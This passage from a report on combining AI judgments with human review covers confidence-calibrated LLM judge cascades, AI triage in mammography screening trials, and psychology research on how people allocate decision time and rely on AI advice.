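Other disputes arise because the instructions are unclear. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-labeling tasks from 14 political science studies, using 13 AI models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers. The models disagreed most on the texts that also divided the students. Clarifying a vague set of labeling rules increased agreement among the students and between the students and the models. Nakamura and colleagues therefore propose that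 people review the texts on which models disagree and use what they find to improve the rules before anyone labels the full collection. If twenty flagged items depend on the same unclear definition, rewriting the definition is more useful than settling the items one at a time.

Flagged items are often hard for everybody, so the row with 75% accuracy may be more realistic than the one with 90%. As with triage, a trial should measure the slow reviewer's accuracy on the flagged items.

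### A cascade with a guarantee

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) developed a way to set the low-confidence trigger so that the AI's verdicts agree with people's at a chosen rate. Their AI judges pick the better of two texts, such as two summaries of the same post. Where several people annotated the same pair, the AI's verdict is compared with the majority's choice.

The confidence figure comes from simulated annotators. The model reads five examples of choices attributed to one annotator, then gives a probability that this annotator would prefer text A. It repeats this with four other sets of examples. The average of the five probabilities determines the verdict and the confidence. If the probabilities are 95%, 90%, 85%, 60% and 40%, the model picks A with 74% confidence.

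On one set of chatbot answers judged by GPT-4, this reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 22 percentage points, using the model's own probability, to 10. When Jung and colleagues gave the examples random labels, the gap was still only 11 points, so most of the improvement on that set probably came from averaging over several prompts rather than from imitating anyone's preferences. Real choices made more difference on the summaries, where the gap was 4 points, compared with 8 for random labels.

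To set the threshold, Jung and colleagues mostly used 500 calibration items that people had already judged. The procedure starts with a strict threshold, such as 0.999, and counts the items above it and how many of their verdicts disagree with people's. From these counts, it calculates the highest plausible disagreement rate, above which so few disagreements would occur less than 10% of the time. If that rate is within the target, the procedure lowers the threshold slightly and tries again. It stops the first time the rate exceeds the target and keeps the last threshold that passed.

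Suppose the target is 90% agreement and 100 calibration items are above the threshold. The threshold passes with up to five disagreements but fails with six, because a true disagreement rate of 10% would produce six or fewer too often, about 12% of the time. The AI therefore has to reach 95% agreement on the sample to certify 90%, which protects against a lucky sample. When Jung and colleagues instead chose the lowest threshold that met the target on the calibration items, GPT-4 met the target on new summaries in only 48% of trials.

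In a cascade, a small, cheap model judges first, and the items it is unsure about go to a stronger model. Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4. They set each model's threshold on the calibration items that the earlier models left undecided. They split the 10% risk of missing the target equally among the three models, so the guarantee holds for the whole cascade.

| Material | Target agreement with people | Items that got a verdict | Trials that met the target |
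| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

GPT-4 alone agreed with people on about 78% of the chatbot answers. The cascade achieved higher agreement by leaving more than a third of the answers undecided. With five simulated annotators, it cost nearly three times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every item. With one annotator, it cost about a third less than that GPT-4 baseline and still gave a verdict on 60.9% of the items.

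If GPT-4 is unsure too, the item gets no verdict and, despite the title, does not go to a person. Sending the undecided 44% of the summaries to the reviewer from the earlier example, who takes six minutes on each, would take an average of 2.7 minutes per summary, more than the two-stage process in that example. The undecided items are also harder for people. On chatbot answers, an average of 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on undecided items, compared with 90.2% on the items the cascade decided.

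### When the guarantee lapses

The guarantee applies to the average over items that get a verdict, not to any single item or to the undecided ones. It also assumes that new items come from the same source as the calibration items. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others. The cascade still met its targets in more than 90% of trials, but at the 85% target the share of items with a verdict fell from 63.2% to 55.4%.

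Larger changes can break guarantees of this kind. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested a related method on tasks such as finding names in text and answering trivia questions. When the material drifted over time, a fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 settings, while a version that kept adjusting missed it in one. When the researchers calibrated on one data set and moved to another, both versions missed the target in 14 of 16 runs, and the runs that met it left almost everything undecided.

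Having more answers to choose from causes a different problem. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, point out that the method relies on agreement rising with confidence. With 20 candidate answers, the probability is spread so thinly that this often fails. They compared pairs of confidence thresholds and counted how often the stricter one gave lower agreement. For one model judging summaries, this share rose from 14% with 5 candidates to 34% with 20. A useless confidence score would give about 50%. Their remedy is to make a shortlist that very probably contains the answer people prefer, then pick from it if the confidence is high enough. If each step is 95% reliable, the final choice agrees with people at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the time, provided that higher confidence doesn't make the shortlist less reliable.

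Other successors mostly improve the AI's side of the process. *SCOPE* (2026) limits the error rate among accepted choices between two texts, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) tries uncertain items a second time before abstaining. Their guarantees, too, cover only accepted verdicts. Nakamura and colleagues' proposal does end with human review, but it does not guarantee that the reviewers will get the disputed items right.

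### Sending part of an item to a person

A long document may need slow review only in places. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divided the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, including clarity, originality and whether the evidence supports the claims. An AI scores all ten, and a human reviewer judges only a few. In its simplest form, their formula for the value of asking a person about aspect j is

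β_j² × Var(r_j).

Here r_j is the part of the human judgment that the AI's scores can't predict, so Var(r_j) is the same kind of leftover variance as in the Neyman rule. β_j measures how strongly that part affects the paper's overall rating. An aspect is worth a person's time only if Var(r_j) and β_j are both reasonably large.

The formula doesn't include the size of the disagreement between the person and the AI. If the AI always scores clarity 0.3 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap is as easy to correct as the one in the product ratings earlier, and a human score adds nothing. Now suppose that when scoring evidence, the AI gives every paper 0.5, while reviewers give half the papers 0.3 and half 0.7. The disagreement is only 0.2, but the AI's scores don't distinguish the two groups. The variance is 0.04 for evidence and zero for clarity. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*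 (Kim, 2026) similarly recommends more human ratings where the AI's are less predictive, in studies where AI rates everything and people rate a sample.

Tan and colleagues tested the formula on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They predicted each paper's average reviewer score on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows the results with GPT-5-mini as the AI.

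| Information used | Average error in points |
| --- | --- |
| AI's own overall score | 1.87 |
| AI's scores on the ten aspects, fitted to past reviews | 0.70 |
| Human judgments on all ten aspects | 0.481 |
| AI's scores plus human judgments on three aspects | 0.475 |

With two other AI models, having humans review three aspects of each paper came within 0.004 and 0.013 points of full human review. The formula picked the same three aspects for every paper: evidence for the claims, originality and significance. Versions that adapted to each paper did slightly worse.

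When people judged two aspects, choosing those with the largest predicted disagreement increased the error by 0.08 to 0.14 points. Choosing aspects at random increased it by about as much.

In this study, an AI extracted the aspect judgments from full published reviews, and the model had to predict the scores in those same reviews. No reviewer wrote a review covering only three aspects. A reviewer who has formed an opinion of the whole paper may let that opinion influence every aspect judgment, which would make any three look more informative than they would be on their own. Tan and colleagues partly checked for this by using one reviewer's judgments to predict the other reviewers' scores. Three aspects then closed 89–94% of the gap between using the AI's scores alone and adding all ten human judgments, down from 94–98%. Matching past scores also doesn't show that the decisions were good.

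Tan and colleagues make no claim about hours saved, because a reviewer still has to read the paper. If reading takes an hour and each aspect adds six minutes, a full ten-aspect review takes two hours and a three-aspect review takes 78 minutes, so dropping 70% of the aspects saves 35% of the time.

The formula also misses problems that are rare but serious. Fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed ethics, so the human judgments on it hardly varied and the formula never selected it. Tan and colleagues recommend that the organization running the review choose some aspects that a person always checks. In their tests, always checking ethics added one question per paper and left the prediction error almost unchanged.

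## What medical image reading shows

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer already combine quick judgments with slower review of doubtful cases. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe the German process in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Two radiologists independently read each woman's mammogram, a set of four breast X-rays. If either finds it suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the program recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound.

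The second reading adds little on most mammograms. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more for about every 2,300 extra readings. Screening still misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70–72% for the German program between 2011 and 2016. Some of the missed cancers were too small to see or had not yet formed, but in studies that Lång and colleagues cite, 20–30% of cancers found between screenings already looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. If both readers judge such a mammogram normal, it does not go to a consensus discussion.

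### The German study

Eisemann and colleagues studied an AI system in the German program from July 2021 to February 2023. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The system comes from the German company Vara, which employed some of the researchers.

The software tags the least suspicious mammograms (56.7% of those in the study) as "normal", and radiologists can see the tag in their worklist before they open the images. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it has a "safety net", an alert that appears only if the radiologist judges the mammogram unsuspicious. The alert marks the suspicious region, and the radiologist then either reconsiders that judgment or rejects the alert. The remaining 42% get neither a tag nor an alert.

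Pairs of radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of them used the AI software and 5.7 when neither did, an increase of 17.6% (plausible range 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without.

More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never would. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers may therefore be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm.

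These rates include a large statistical correction, because radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software. Some read the tagged mammograms with it, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because that software could enlarge all four images at once. The AI group therefore received too many easy cases. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to the kinds of cases and pairs of readers that were common in both groups. Before the correction, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0.

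The safety-net alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their judgment in 1,077 of these cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other reader might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected the remaining 1,156 alerts, and learning how many of those women had cancer will take two to three years of follow-up.

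### Reading times

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal, 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds on safety-net cases. Some readings took much longer, which raised the averages to 39 seconds for tagged mammograms and 67 seconds for all others.

The risks of cancer differed far more than the reading times. In the AI group, radiologists found cancer in about one in 7,700 tagged mammograms and one in 64 of the others, a 120-fold difference. The logarithmic rule would therefore give each untagged mammogram extra reading time equal to 4.8 times what a radiologist needs to find a visible cancer. The actual difference in average reading time, 28 seconds, would be about right if finding a visible cancer takes roughly six seconds, but nobody measured that.

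The tag may not account for the whole difference in reading time. Eisemann and colleagues could record times only in the AI group, so they had no comparison with radiologists who couldn't see the tag. Tagged mammograms are also easier, so radiologists would probably read them faster even without the tag. The software could also list them one after another for quick reading. The 99 seconds can include a second look after the alert.

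A study of chest X-rays comes closer to isolating the effect of showing the AI's results. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2023) timed 11 radiologists at a South Korean hospital as they read 18,680 images over four months of ordinary work. The AI analyzed every image, but the radiologists could see its results in only two of those months.

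| What the AI found | Average time, results hidden | Average time, results shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing abnormal | 13.1 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| Something abnormal | 18.4 seconds | 18.6 seconds |
| All images | 14.8 seconds | 13.3 seconds |

Showing radiologists the AI's results saved time only when the AI had found nothing. They read those images 7.8 seconds faster than the others when the results were shown and 5.3 seconds faster when they were hidden, so about 70% of the gap came from the images themselves. If mammograms are similar, the tag accounts for less than half of the difference in the German reading times.

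The saving of about two seconds is uncertain. The AI rated fewer images abnormal in the months when its results were visible (37% compared with 45%), possibly because radiologists used the scores to pick easier cases. Shin and colleagues also left out readings longer than 51 seconds, which were 12% of the total. They didn't measure accuracy, so the faster readings may have missed more abnormalities. They cite another study, at health screening centers, in which AI made radiologists slower on normal X-rays and faster on abnormal ones.

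In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists in Singapore read the same 500 mammograms twice, first without AI and later with it. With AI, they were 18 seconds faster on cases without cancer and 11 seconds faster on cases with cancer, and their accuracy did not fall. They may have been faster partly because of practice, since the AI reading always came second. Half of the cases were cancers, a much higher share than in ordinary screening.

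### What if nobody read the tagged mammograms?

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if every tagged mammogram had counted as normal without anyone reading it. They removed every recall and cancer that came from a tagged mammogram from the AI group's results. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher in the actual study. The recall rate would have been 15% lower than in the control group, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer mammograms to read.

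The result changes so little because the tagged mammograms in the AI group led to 1,905 recalls but only 20 cancer diagnoses, or 95 recalls per cancer, compared with about 6 for the other mammograms. If both readers took the average times, they spent about 170 hours per cancer found on tagged mammograms and less than two and a half hours per cancer on the rest. Tagged mammograms accounted for 46% of the reading time and 1.2% of the cancers found.

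The calculation may understate how many cancers would be missed if radiologists skipped the mammograms tagged as normal. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the software had rated normal. At the same rate, those in the AI group would have found about 36 instead of 20. The tag may have made them less careful, which would be over-reliance. But the difference is at the edge of what chance could produce, and radiologists may have switched to their usual software when a tagged mammogram looked suspicious, which would have moved some of the cancers to the control group. Even 36 missed cancers would be only about 2% of the number found in the AI group.

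The calculation also assumes that radiologists would judge the remaining mammograms exactly as they did when the easy ones were mixed in. A Spanish trial published in March 2026 gives some reason to doubt this. It compared standard double reading of all mammograms with an AI strategy that left low-risk mammograms unread and had radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read about a third of the mammograms under the AI strategy and that cancer detection rose by 15%. But recalls also rose by nearly 15%, whereas the German calculation showed them falling by about the same amount. The two programs used AI differently on the mammograms that radiologists did read, so removing the easy cases may not have caused the increase in recalls.

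### One reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a system in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram and AI decided which ones needed a second radiologist. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to standard double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

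The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks highlighting suspicious areas, but only after reading the images without them.

An interim report by Lång and colleagues shows how well the score separated the cases among roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

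| Risk score | Readers | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The mammograms with two readers made up 7% of the total and contained 85% of the cancers found. A second reader would have had very few cancers left to find in the lowest-risk group, unless the first readers were missing most of the cancers there.

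In the full trial, radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a 29% increase, with nearly the same number of false alarms (772 and 765). The number of readings fell by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248. The share of cases sent to consensus barely changed, at 3.8% compared with 3.7%, although the researchers had worried that people reading alone would send more. This may not hold in other designs. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review by Roy, Sossavi and Molière, concludes that replacing the second reader with AI may just move work to the people who settle disagreements.

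A 44% cut in readings also doesn't mean 44% less work. Lång and colleagues did not measure reading time, and most of the readings the AI saved were of low-risk mammograms, which are probably quick to read. Reading is also only part of a radiologist's job. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* found that halving screening readings in Norway would have a low to moderate effect on total workload at breast centers.

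The latest results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. They are the best available count of what screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The true rate with AI could plausibly be from 35% lower to 18% higher than without it. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial supports the conclusion that dropping most second readings did no serious harm, but it doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

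Screening found 80.5% of the known cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. Most of this improvement comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may help some of these women, but others may never have needed treatment. The AI group had no more low-grade carcinoma in situ than the control group, which is somewhat reassuring.

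The trial combined choosing one reader or two with showing radiologists the AI's scores and marks, so it can't separate the effects of the two. The researchers showed the scores hoping that radiologists would be slower to raise an alarm on low-risk mammograms and quicker to raise one on high-risk ones. But radiologists did not simply follow the AI, because they recalled only 38.9% of women in the highest-risk 1%, although they were told to recall all of them except those whose finding was an obvious false alarm.

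MASAI used one AI system and one brand of mammography machine. A larger trial launched in England in November and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### What carries over to rating AI outputs

A company checking chatbot answers could easily copy both designs. It could assign one reviewer to answers that are probably right and two to doubtful ones. Like the safety net, it could show the AI's objection only after a reviewer has accepted an answer. Unlike the Google DeepMind raters who saw the AI's verdict first, the German radiologists had already formed an opinion when the alert appeared, and they rejected just over half of the alerts.

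The savings may be much smaller when people review AI outputs, because errors in those outputs are usually far more common than breast cancer. The "safe" items in the running example have an error risk of one in 50, about 150 times the rate at which the German radiologists found cancer in tagged mammograms. Skipping review of 10,000 "safe" items would therefore leave about 200 errors uncaught, compared with one or two cancers that radiologists would have found in 10,000 tagged mammograms. But people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so someone checking AI outputs may stay alert more easily than a radiologist.

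Experience also matters. Eleven of the 16 MASAI radiologists read more than 5,000 mammograms a year, which gives them a good basis for overruling the AI, whereas the original DeepMind raters were beginners. The software in these trials also had a narrower task than a system that judges chatbot answers on any subject. For instance, Vara's thresholds came from earlier mammograms representative of German screening.

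The hardest part of medical image reading to reproduce when reviewing chatbot answers is the later confirmation of the truth. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious finding is cancer, and cancer registries reveal many of the cases that every reader missed. Few chatbot answers have anything like a registry, so random audits would have to take its place, and they may need to be large. Even with registry data on more than 100,000 women, the MASAI trial could not establish whether the difference between 82 and 93 interval cancers was real.

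## How people divide their time when left to themselves

Radiologists in the screening trials could see an AI's score before deciding how long to look at a mammogram. People without such a score mostly go by how hard an item feels. Psychologists and economists have studied how well that works, mainly with memory tasks, searches for hidden objects, and choices between snacks or lotteries.

### Too long on close choices

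When two chatbot replies are nearly equal in quality, it is hard for a rater to pick the better one, but a wrong choice does little harm. When one reply is much better, the choice is easy and a mistake does more harm.

Many everyday choices are hard because the options are close in value, which also means that little depends on the choice. Oud and colleagues (2016), in *Irrational time allocation in decision-making*, argue that people should therefore spend relatively little time on these choices. Their subjects spent too much time on them, for example when choosing between foods they liked about equally. Incentives to spend the time on choices where the better option was worth much more had no effect. Oud and colleagues also used a dot task, which Bhui (2019) later used, where pay depended on the number of dots, so close comparisons were again both difficult and unimportant.

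To show that the extra time was a mistake, Oud and colleagues cut people off when a decision took too long, and people then used their time better. *Benefits of Neuroeconomic Modeling* (Krajbich, Oud and Fehr, 2014) had already reported that a time limit left people better off. If the long decisions had been worth the time, a limit should have made people worse off. The two papers share authors, so they don't independently confirm each other.

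Other researchers find that people slow down when options are close. *Item memorability has no influence on value-based decisions* (2022) found this with pictures of foods and again with only their names. Researchers disagree about whether slowing down is irrational.

Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2017), in *Risky Decisions and the Opportunity Costs of Time*, argue that spending longer on close choices needn't be a mistake. The value of another second is the gap in value between the options, multiplied by how much that second raises the chance of picking the better one. When the options are close, the gap is small, but another second may raise that chance more. When the choice is easy, the answer is obvious almost at once, so further thought adds nothing.

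The allocation formula shows how both sides could be right. Suppose the stakes are proportional to the gap and the search time is inversely proportional to it. If gaps of 10 cents or less aren't worth any thought, the best amounts of time to spend on larger gaps are as follows.

| Gap in value between the options | Best time, as a share of the longest |
| --- | --- |
| 10 cents or less | 0% |
| 15 cents | 73% |
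| 27 cents | 100% |
| 50 cents | 87% |
| $1 | 63% |

Slowing down as the gap shrinks from a dollar to 27 cents is a good use of time, but continuing to slow down below 27 cents wastes it. The exact figures depend on the two assumptions, but they show why slower decisions on closer choices can't settle the argument. The cut-off experiments are better evidence because they changed how long people took and measured the result.

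### Why the standard for stopping should fall

A person usually can't see the gap in advance. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, work out what such a person should do. In their model, the person receives noisy evidence about the value of each option, incurs a constant cost c per unit of time, and stops once the evidence favors one option strongly enough. The person initially expects the values to follow a bell curve with variance σ₀², and α measures how noisy the evidence is.

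If the evidence is still balanced after a long time, the options are probably about equally good. There is then little to gain from finding out which is better. The person has also gathered so much evidence by then that another second would hardly change the estimate. For both reasons, the threshold for stopping should eventually fall towards zero. For long decisions it is approximately

b(t) = 1 / [2c·(1/σ₀² + t/α²)].

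Once a decision has taken a long time, doubling that time roughly halves the lead an option should need to be chosen.

Someone who knew that one option was better by exactly a dollar, but not which one, should instead keep the threshold where it was. Balanced evidence would just be bad luck, since one option is certainly worth a dollar more. The older and more common version of the model assumes this kind of knowledge.

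Fudenberg and colleagues fitted thresholds to data from individual people and found that the approximately optimal falling threshold fit more people than a constant threshold or one that fell exponentially. Many people therefore seem to lower their threshold as time passes, but perhaps not fast enough. Olschewski, Mullett and Stewart ran two experiments for *Optimal Allocation of Time in Risky Choices under Opportunity Costs*, in which people chose between lotteries with or without prior information about the difference in value. Those without it took too long to stop.

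Fact-checking differs from choosing between options of unknown value, because a wrong drug dose is just as dangerous when it is hard to verify. Fudenberg and colleagues discuss a related model in which the person knows the stakes but not how clear the evidence will be. A long delay then suggests only that the evidence is weak. The threshold should still fall over time, but in proportion to 1/√t instead of the 1/t that applies when the options' values are unknown. When the time spent quadruples, the threshold falls to a half instead of a quarter.

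A rater who has spent a long time comparing two similar replies should probably just pick one, but a reviewer stuck on a drug dose has more reason to continue or to escalate the item.

### Slow answers are less accurate, but not because they are slow

In this kind of model, the odds that a person has chosen correctly at the moment of stopping are

e^(δ·b(t)/α²),

where δ is the drift rate, which is higher for clearer items. Time affects the odds only through the threshold. A person who takes longer has gathered more evidence, but a person who stopped early did so because the evidence was unusually strong. With a constant threshold, these two effects cancel exactly, and slow and fast answers to the same item are equally accurate. With a falling threshold, the slow answers are less accurate.

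Differences between items add to this. The table assumes a constant threshold and sets the average time for the clear item at 1.

| Item | Threshold | Accuracy | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | Normal | 88% | 1 |
| Half as clear | Normal | 73% | 1.2 |
| Half as clear | Doubled | 88% | 4 |

The last two rows concern the same item, and there the extra time raises accuracy from 73% to 88%. So the lower accuracy with longer time in the first two rows does not necessarily mean that taking longer leads to mistakes.

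Hausfeld and Resnjanskij separated the two effects in an experiment. People chose between pairs of lotteries, and their pay shrank with every second they took, at a rate the researchers varied randomly. The researchers counted a choice as an error if it didn't fit the person's preferences, which they estimated from the choices.

In the raw data, slower choices were more often wrong, but harder choices also take longer. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij therefore looked only at the differences in time caused by the random cost, which were unrelated to difficulty. There, more time led to markedly fewer errors.

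The pattern can reverse again when different people are compared. Fudenberg and colleagues cite studies in which people who responded faster on a given task were less likely to be correct, which their model would explain if impulsive people find thinking more burdensome. A reviewer's slow answers may most need a second look, but the slowest reviewer on the team may still be the most accurate, so telling that reviewer to hurry could make the results worse.

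### Lessons from students

Students who decide how long to study each item have a similar problem to reviewers with a batch to check. In 1988 the psychologists Nelson and Leonesio reported that people studying at their own pace gave more time to items they expected to find hard. When the instructions stressed accuracy over speed, people studied for much longer but remembered little or nothing more, which Nelson and Leonesio called the "labor-in-vain effect". They had apparently continued studying after reaching the flat part of the accuracy curve.

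In most such experiments, people had short items and plenty of time. When Son and Metcalfe (2000) instead gave people more reading than they could finish, participants spent more time on the texts they judged easy. Participants given sonnets preferred the easy ones under high time pressure and had no clear preference under moderate pressure.

The allocation formula produces the same switch, because the items that take longest to search drop out first as the budget shrinks. In the running example, if a minute became twice as valuable, an item with a 15% risk would get no time if searching it took 3.8 minutes or more, down from 7.6.

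So people can consider the return on their time, at least when they obviously can't do everything. A reviewer whose queue has no visible end may never realize this, and may keep spending the most time on the hardest items.

Ackerman (2014) studied how long people work on problems that have a right answer. Their confidence rose while they worked on a problem, yet the answers that took longest ended up with the lowest confidence. Ackerman's explanation is that people start with a target confidence, such as 90%, and lower it as time passes. They lowered it more under time pressure or when the incentives were low.

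Even mentioning the expected time can have this effect. In *Falling Behind*, Bhui asked people to judge the direction of moving dots and told some of them how long a block of trials would take. Those who were told gathered less evidence per decision once they had gone past that time, and lost rewards as a result. A note that a batch of reviews takes about an hour might therefore make a slow reviewer rush the last items, even if nobody enforces the time.

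### People notice the cost of time more than the stakes

People speed up when they lose more by taking longer. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij found this, as did Olschewski and colleagues. Dzionara and Witzig (2024), in *Behavioral Time Choices in Speed-Accuracy Trade-offs*, found the same in a demanding visual search task with a correct solution and a reward that shrank over time.

Dzionara and Witzig also compared two ways of choosing how long to take. When people chose while working, their times depended on their ability and the cost of time, and overconfidence had no detectable effect. When the same people had to set a time in advance, those who overrated their ability allowed themselves less time. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a reviewer's plan for the day is more vulnerable to overconfidence than decisions made item by item.

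People respond less well to the stakes. Stuchlý's 2021 thesis on perceptual decisions, *Examining the impact of reward landscape modulation on decision threshold selection*, found that people didn't adjust their decision thresholds to match the penalties for errors, and that their thresholds were furthest from the best setting where a poor threshold hurt them most. Bhui's thesis found that people departed significantly from the best use of their time when difficulty and pay varied.

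Dzionara and Witzig describe an experiment by Avoyan and colleagues (2023) that may help to explain this. Before playing a set of games, people planned their time partly according to the payoffs, but the time they then spent looking at each game depended on its complexity. A content moderator could similarly plan to focus on threats of violence but spend much of the afternoon on a confusing but harmless post.

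Nothing in these experiments suggests that people weight stakes and risk equally, as the allocation formula does. But the sums of money were small, and a doctor checking a prescription may be more alert to the stakes than a student looking at dots. People can also respond to a number on the screen. Agarwal and colleagues found that participants spent less time on statements when the AI's displayed confidence was high. People might respond to a display of each item's stakes too, but none of these experiments tested this.

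People also vary a lot in how well they manage their time. Rattini gave students a version of the University of Bologna's admission test. Some could work as they liked, while others had to follow a fixed order or spend a fixed time on each task. The restrictions helped students who otherwise divided their effort badly and hurt those who were good at organizing themselves.

### When errors are rare

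A reviewer who rarely finds an error tends to stop looking sooner. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among overlapping objects, similar to a suitcase's contents in an airport scanner, and varied how often a tool was present.

| Images with a target | Share of targets missed | Targets missed per 1,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- |
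| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

When targets were rarest, people gave up in less time than they needed, on average, to find a target that was there.

Some of this cutback is sensible, because a lower risk justifies less time. The rule for a single draft would cut effort even more than the people in the experiment did, because it keeps the number of misses per 1,000 items constant. Under that rule, a searcher who accepted 35 misses per 1,000 items at 50% prevalence would miss 35% of the targets at 10% prevalence and wouldn't search at all at 1%.

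The rule assumes, though, that every miss is equally harmful. If the rare target is a bomb, a long search is justified even when a bomb is unlikely to be present, but a searcher used to seeing few targets may still give up too early.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) questioned whether people were really failing to see rare targets. When people could correct their previous answer, most of the effect of rarity disappeared, so many of the misses may have been slips by people who had got used to pressing "no". But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that with harder images, people often missed rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

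The effect also occurs among experts in ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. In that session, they may have searched for longer and also been more willing to call a doubtful case cancer.

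Random audits of items that triage has accepted can have the same problem. If the AI is right on 98% of those items, the auditor finds an error in only one in 50 and may start to skim. Adding some items with known errors would make errors less rare, but whoever calculates the AI's error rate would need to leave those items out.

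## Whether people notice when the AI is wrong

If reviewers slowed down whenever the AI was wrong, and only then, they would have little need for a plan for dividing their review time. That would require three things, each of which could be true without the others: people follow wrong advice less often than right advice, they spend longer on wrong advice, and they use the extra time to reach better answers.

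### Two rates of reliance

In many of these experiments, people answer alone, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. The most informative cases are those where the advice contradicts the first answer. Researchers summarize these cases with two rates. The first is how often people who were wrong switch to the AI's correct answer, and the second is how often people who were right keep their answer when the AI's advice is wrong.

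Someone who ignores the AI switches to right advice 0% of the time and keeps their correct answers 100% of the time, while someone who always obeys it scores 100% and 0%. Only a person who can tell right advice from wrong scores high on both. A high rate of keeping correct answers therefore doesn't prove that people notice errors, because people who ignore the AI have one too. It is more useful to compare how often people switch to right advice (s) with how often they switch to wrong advice (w, which is 100% minus the rate of keeping correct answers).

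Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the AI is right in a share r of the disagreements. The advice then changes the number of correct answers per disagreement by

r·s − (1 − r)·w.

If someone can't tell right advice from wrong, s and w are equal, and this becomes s·(2r − 1). That is positive whenever the AI is right in more than half of the disagreements, so AI advice can raise accuracy even if nobody notices its errors.

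### Following right and wrong advice

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. Each rated 24 pictures of skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, then saw an AI's rating and could revise their own. The dermatologists knew the AI was right about 80% of the time. The researchers had made it wrong on five of the 24 pictures.

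The dermatologists kept a correct answer against wrong advice in 487 of 569 cases (86%). This is weak evidence of good judgment, because they seldom changed their answers even when the advice was right. They switched from a wrong answer to right advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%), compared with 14% for switching from a correct answer to wrong advice.

The scoring probably makes the dermatologists look worse than they were. Ratings near the middle of the scale counted as wrong whatever the correct diagnosis. A dermatologist who moved from 65 to 55 on a malignant lesion after wrong advice therefore counted as having switched, while one who moved from 35 to 55 after right advice did not. But even if dermatologists actually switched more often after right advice than after wrong advice, the difference would be small.

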